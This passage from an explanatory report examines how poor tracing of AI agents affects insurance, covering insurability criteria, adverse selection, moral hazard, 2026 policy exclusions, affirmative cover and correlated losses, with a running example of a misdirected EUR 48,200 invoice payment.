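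Such a contract gives the supplier a reason to keep logs, which the general law may not do. Under the directive, the contract can divide a loss between the companies but can't reduce what an injured person may claim. The directive also lets a manufacturer waive its claims against a small firm that supplied a software component, so manufacturers should check their contracts for such waivers.

A large model developer is unlikely to accept all these terms from a small customer. In that case, the company should keep its own copy of every request and response at its gateways. It would also still have these records if the supplier went bankrupt.

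## Why insurers may refuse systems they cannot trace

The company in the invoice example may also try to recover its EUR 48,200 from an insurer. Its policies may not cover the loss, because in 2026 many US insurers obtained permission to exclude AI losses from standard business policies. Poor tracing makes agents harder to insure, but it is probably not the main reason for these exclusions. They apply equally to companies with excellent logs, and some losses would be too large for an insurer to cover even if it could trace them all.

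### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. It has to be able to estimate those losses and survive a bad year. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank:

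| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic checks, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | One fault can disrupt many businesses |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Misinformation and fines can be expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses occur to estimate their rate | Little data so far |
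| Information asymmetry | The customer doesn't know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how businesses manage them |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers the losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small companies most |
| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
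| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Some output is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

The three worst criteria are maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. The Geneva Association (2026) names the same three in a later copy of the summary.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports this assessment inconsistently. In one passage, generative AI fails the same three criteria, strains five more and causes little difficulty for one. In another, it fails on loss frequency instead of average loss and strains the other six. The first version fits the original, because Jia and colleagues expect losses to become frequent enough to estimate in the medium term.

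Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. The ratings cover all generative AI, including chatbots and image generators. An agent that can make payments may be riskier than generative AI as a whole, although its losses are easier to express in money.

Tracing could help an insurer decide whether a policy covers a loss, set premiums, check that the customer kept its promises, and recover the money from whoever caused the loss.

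### Does the policy cover the loss?

Insurance policies differ in their triggers, the events that oblige the insurer to pay, so the company may need to know what happened before it knows which policy to claim on. If a fraudulent email deceived the agents, the loss probably belongs under a crime policy, which CSIS believes most companies don't have. If a thief stole the payment agent's credential, a cyber policy might apply. If a vendor's software dropped a warning, the vendor may have insurance against professional mistakes. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* sorts hypothetical incidents similarly, for example by placing an agent's leak of its login details under cyber insurance.

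A trace can also hurt the customer's claim. CSIS cites advice that security managers check how their cyber insurance policies define "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, a policy may not pay for what an agent did on its own. A log showing that the payment agent acted would then give the insurer a reason to refuse the claim.

The number of events can also affect how much the insurer pays. Suppose the agents sent three payments of EUR 20,000 to the same false account, and under the policy the company must bear the first EUR 10,000 of loss from each event. If one email caused all three payments, the insurer might count one event and pay EUR 50,000. If three separate mistakes caused them, it would pay EUR 30,000. Records of where the account number came from would help settle how many events there were.

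### How poor information drives up the price

Suppose an insurer covers a loss of EUR 500,000. Half the firms in the market are careful and have a 1% chance of this loss each year. The other half are careless and have a 9% chance. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, the fair yearly prices are:

```
careful firm:    0.01 × 500,000 = EUR 5,000
careless firm:   0.09 × 500,000 = EUR 45,000
average:         (5,000 + 45,000) / 2 = EUR 25,000
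```

An insurer that can't tell the firms apart has to charge all of them EUR 25,000. Careful firms might pay somewhat more than EUR 5,000 to insure the risk, but many would not pay five times as much. If half of the careful firms leave, two-thirds of the remaining customers are careless, and the price has to rise to about EUR 31,700. This drives out more of the careful firms. Once they have all gone, the price is EUR 45,000. Economists call this process adverse selection.

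Some evidence suggests that adverse selection could affect AI insurance. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make corporate insurance decisions in six countries and found that demand was higher among businesses that used generative AI often or had suffered severe failures. But adverse selection depends on differences that the insurer can't discover, and an insurer can ask about usage and past failures on the application form. A business with more at stake would also want more insurance even if the insurer knew everything about it.

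Insurers learn about those differences slowly from past claims. A careful firm has a 95% chance of getting through five years without a loss, but a careless firm has a 62% chance. That record therefore raises the probability that a firm is careful from 50% to only about 60%. Decision records contain far more information. If a firm's agents pay 400 new accounts a year, an insurer can count how many of those accounts a person confirmed, without waiting for a loss.

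Even an imperfect check would help. If a review of the records classified 80% of each group correctly, the fair price would be EUR 13,000 for firms that passed and EUR 37,000 for those that failed. A careful firm that passed would save EUR 12,000 compared with the common price, which could easily cover the cost of the review. But one careful firm in five would fail and pay more than before.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,000 traces from software engineering tasks. Controls that depended on the trace reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Experts audited 300 traces and accepted 295 of the labels unchanged. The result suggests that traces contain useful information about risk, but it comes from coding tasks, not insurance claims.

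Insurers can also separate careful firms from careless ones without seeing any records, by offering a cheap policy with little cover. A careful firm could buy EUR 50,000 of cover at its fair price of EUR 500. The same cover would be worth EUR 4,500 to a careless firm, but that firm would have to bear the remaining EUR 450,000 of a loss itself. If the cheap policy covers little enough, careless firms will prefer to pay the full price for full cover. Poor information therefore doesn't have to end the market, but it can leave careful firms with very little insurance.

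### Did the company keep its promises?

An insurer might charge the invoice company less if someone phones suppliers before the agents pay a new account. Once the company has its policy, it may stop making those calls because the insurer will bear most of any loss. Insurers call this moral hazard. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers respond by requiring audits, certification, incident reports or limits on how a customer uses AI.

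The confirmation field in the decision record for the EUR 48,200 payment was empty. If the policy required a phone call to confirm the payment, the insurer could use the record to reduce or refuse the claim, as far as the law allows. Without a record, the outcome of the claim might depend on who had to prove whether the call took place. An insurer that relies on such calls should therefore make the record a condition of the policy.

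A log would also show whether the missing call was an exception. A company that confirmed 399 of 400 new accounts has a working control that failed once, while a company that confirmed only 100 of 400 mostly ignored its promise. The policy could reasonably treat the two differently.

### Recovering the money from a vendor

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, which is called recourse, or subrogation. To sue, the insurer needs the same evidence as the customer would, including a record of what passed between the agents.

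Even with a complete record, an insurer may recover little from a vendor, because vendors limit their liability by contract. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months, and other model developers offer comparable terms. If the invoice company had paid its model developer EUR 6,000 in that time under such terms, the insurer could recover at most EUR 6,000 of the EUR 48,200 from the developer. Several large developers compensate customers for intellectual property claims, but that would not cover a misdirected payment.

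The insurer may also need evidence held by the company it wants to sue. After the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of its agents' actions. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed, and that Hugging Face had little leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. Better tracing inside OpenAI would not by itself have given Hugging Face or its insurer access to the records.

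### Exclusions in 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use. Its exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026 and may appear in a business's general liability policy as forms CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

Insurers generally need approval from state regulators to change their standard wording. CSIS cites an April 2026 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damages. LaPorte (2026) writes in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that insurers have won such approvals in all 50 states. Neither figure measures how many businesses have lost cover. The insurer AIG, for example, has said it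 has no current plans to use its exclusion.

W.R. Berkley, another insurer, proposed a very broad exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under this wording, a company could lose its cover over an accusation that AI played a part, even if its logs proved that no agent was involved.

The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow their cover through definitions, application questions or revised standard forms. These changes may be less obvious than a new exclusion, and a company that searches its policy only for the words "artificial intelligence" could miss them.

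### Silent and affirmative cover

Many existing policies neither explicitly cover nor explicitly exclude AI losses. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) calls this "silent AI" exposure and warns that customers may discover gaps in their cover only when they make a claim. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that most of it is in cyber, general liability, technology and directors' policies. AIUC's researchers consider these risks "largely unpriced", according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

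AIUC has a commercial interest in this warning because it insures, audits and certifies agents (Fortune, 2025). The 90% estimate also describes which policies contain the exposure, not how much insurers will lose. But if the estimate is roughly right, insurers already bear a good deal of risk from agents they have never tried to trace. They seem to have accepted most of this risk by accident, so we can infer little from it about what they would choose to cover.

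Affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses, is still a small market. CSIS gives these examples:

- Armilla covers AI errors and underperformance, with limits of up to USD 25 million per customer.
- AIUC offers up to USD 50 million per customer.
- Testudo launched a product in January 2026 for businesses that face lawsuits over their use of generative AI.
- CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026.
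- AXA XL extended its cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models.

These limits far exceed what the invoice company needs, although it might not qualify for AXA XL's extension if it only uses another company's model. They are low for a large AI developer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to USD 300 million, while Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of USD 1.5 billion.

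AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says in its abstract, on GovAI's page for the report, that affirmative cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. The plan includes shared incident data, common standards and monitoring of insured agents, which would all require better records than most companies keep now.

### Which records insurers ask for

Insurers have asked for surprisingly little so far. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, which found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI before selling a policy. Some now ask for more:

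| Insurer or standard | What the customer has to show | Could it explain the EUR 48,200 payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Beazley | Answers to structured questions about AI governance | No |
| Munich Re | The model's error rate, which its experts examine | No, but it could show how often the model makes mistakes |
| AIUC-1 | That the AI system keeps activity logs | Possibly, if the logs connect all four agents |

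AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents, requires activity logging and repeats the check every 12 months, according to the copy on myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* page. The logs should include inputs, processing steps and outputs, and should help people investigate incidents. Tamper-evident logs are only a supplementary measure, so a company could presumably meet the standard with a log that its own staff can edit unnoticed.

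The evidence the standard asks for is also rather weak. A typical example is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, which shows that someone switched logging on but not that an investigator could trace a payment back to the finance manager. The description of the control doesn't mention the person who authorised a task. An insurer would learn more from a traceability drill on 20 payments it picked itself from the bank's list.

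### Insurers already cover decisions they can't explain

Insurers cover surgeons, lawyers and accounts clerks without knowing how each one reasons. They can set a price because they know how often people in each job make expensive mistakes. Being unable to explain an AI agent's reasoning therefore doesn't by itself make the agent uninsurable.

Jia and colleagues partly blur this distinction when they describe the flaws of generative AI as "untraceable and unauditable" by developers because its decision-making is hard to understand. That difficulty applies to the model's internal computation, not to the path of an account number from an email to the bank.

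But the comparison with people does support keeping good records. In *AI agents leave insurers with no clear claims trail*, Naicker writes that an employee's decision usually leaves emails, an approval under the employee's name and a job title that indicates what the employee was allowed to approve. An investigator may have to combine records from several systems to reconstruct an agent's decision. Naicker runs a technology company and is giving an opinion, but the contrast seems fair, because an insurer that covers a clerk can usually find out who approved a payment even though it doesn't know the clerk's reasons.

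Cyber insurance is a more direct precedent. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) examined 994 cyber losses and applied Berliner's criteria for insurability. It found serious problems with interrelated losses, missing data and information asymmetry, and AI has much the same problems. Yet by the late 2010s, US businesses were paying several billion dollars a year for separate cyber policies, according to CSIS.

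The cyber insurance market grew even though insurers could not see much of their customers' security. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, academics whose work CSIS discusses, concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements remained shallow. This is good evidence that insurers can sell cover for systems they can't properly inspect. But the market took about 20 years to mature, and it improved customers' security much less than its supporters had hoped.

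### Paying for errors without tracing their cause

Some policies pay without anyone having to establish the cause of a failure. Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, pays when an AI model performs below the level that the insurer and the customer agreed on. The price depends on the model's error rate, and the policy can pay for a customer's own losses without a legal claim (Geneva Association, 2025).

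For example, suppose the policy allows the document reader to miscopy account numbers on 0.5% of invoices and pays EUR 100 for each further error. If the agent miscopies 80 numbers in 10,000 invoices, that is 30 more than the 50 allowed, so the insurer pays EUR 3,000 without anyone having to find out why the agent made the mistakes.

This policy would pay nothing for the EUR 48,200 payment, because the document reader copied the fraudulent account number correctly. A policy that covered payments to the wrong account would include the error, but one wrong payment in 10,000 is an error rate of only 0.01%, which would probably be within the allowance. Performance cover suits frequent, easily measured mistakes better than a single expensive decision, which is where a company most needs a trace.

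Performance cover also depends on records, in this case of the agent's results. Somebody has to compare enough of those results with the correct answers. If the company or the vendor does this, the insurer needs a way to check the comparison.

### When one fault causes a thousand claims

Many companies use models from the same few developers, so one faulty update could cause losses at all of them. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of losing EUR 500,000 in a year. The expected total is EUR 5 million whether the losses are independent or not, but the worst years look very different:

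| | Independent losses | One shared fault affects every customer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per year | EUR 5 million | EUR 5 million |
| Most years | About 10 customers claim | Nobody claims |
| A very bad year | In 99 years out of 100, at most 18 customers claim, costing EUR 9 million | In one year out of 100, all 1,000 claim, costing EUR 500 million |

An insurer could plan for a year that costs EUR 9 million, but one that costs EUR 500 million would use up a century of premiums. With perfect logs, investigators could quickly find the faulty update, but the insurer would still owe the money. It might recover some from the developer, depending on the contracts and what the developer could afford.

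Records of which model each customer uses would help the insurer limit the danger beforehand. It could insure no more than 100 customers per model, so that a fault in one model would cost it at most EUR 50 million. To cover all 1,000 customers this way, it would need at least ten models that are unlikely to fail together, and the market may not offer that many. The insurer would also have to keep these records up to date, because a vendor may switch its agents to another model during the year.

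Governments have covered some other risks of this kind. The United States created public schemes for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and CSIS proposes something similar for the most catastrophic AI losses. Such a scheme would need to define what counts as a single AI event, and investigators would need good traces to show which losses belonged to it. But the reason for the scheme would be the size of the losses, not any difficulty in tracing them.

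### How much of the refusal is due to poor tracing?

No available figure divides insurers' refusals by cause, so how far poor tracing explains them is a matter of judgement. The best direct evidence is the wording of the exclusions. Those that CSIS describes depend on whether a claim involves AI, not on whether the customer can trace its agents. The reasons AIG gave in its filing were that generative AI is a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase. If poor tracing were the main concern, more insurers would probably offer an exception for customers with good records.

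Tracing matters more indirectly, by providing information that insurers lack. CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental problem and believes the others would be easier to fix if insurers solved it. That is plausible for the average loss, because insurers could gradually learn what a typical incident costs from reliable records of many incidents. It is much less convincing for the maximum possible loss, which depends on how many companies use the same model.

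Tracing only partly solves the information asymmetry between insurers and companies. Insurers also want to know which models a company uses, what it uses them for and who supervises them. The company can answer those questions with an inventory and an organisational chart. It needs traces to show that its controls worked in practice and to explain a particular loss.

Poor tracing therefore probably explains a minor part of the general exclusions, and a larger part of the high prices, low limits and disputed claims. Being untraceable does not always make a system uninsurable, since insurers bear risks they can't trace in detail through silent cover, cyber insurance and performance cover. Refusal is more plausible for a policy written for one company whose agents can each make large payments, because the insurer has to judge that particular system. It would have good reason to refuse if the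 company could not show who had authorised the payments or whether anyone had checked the accounts.
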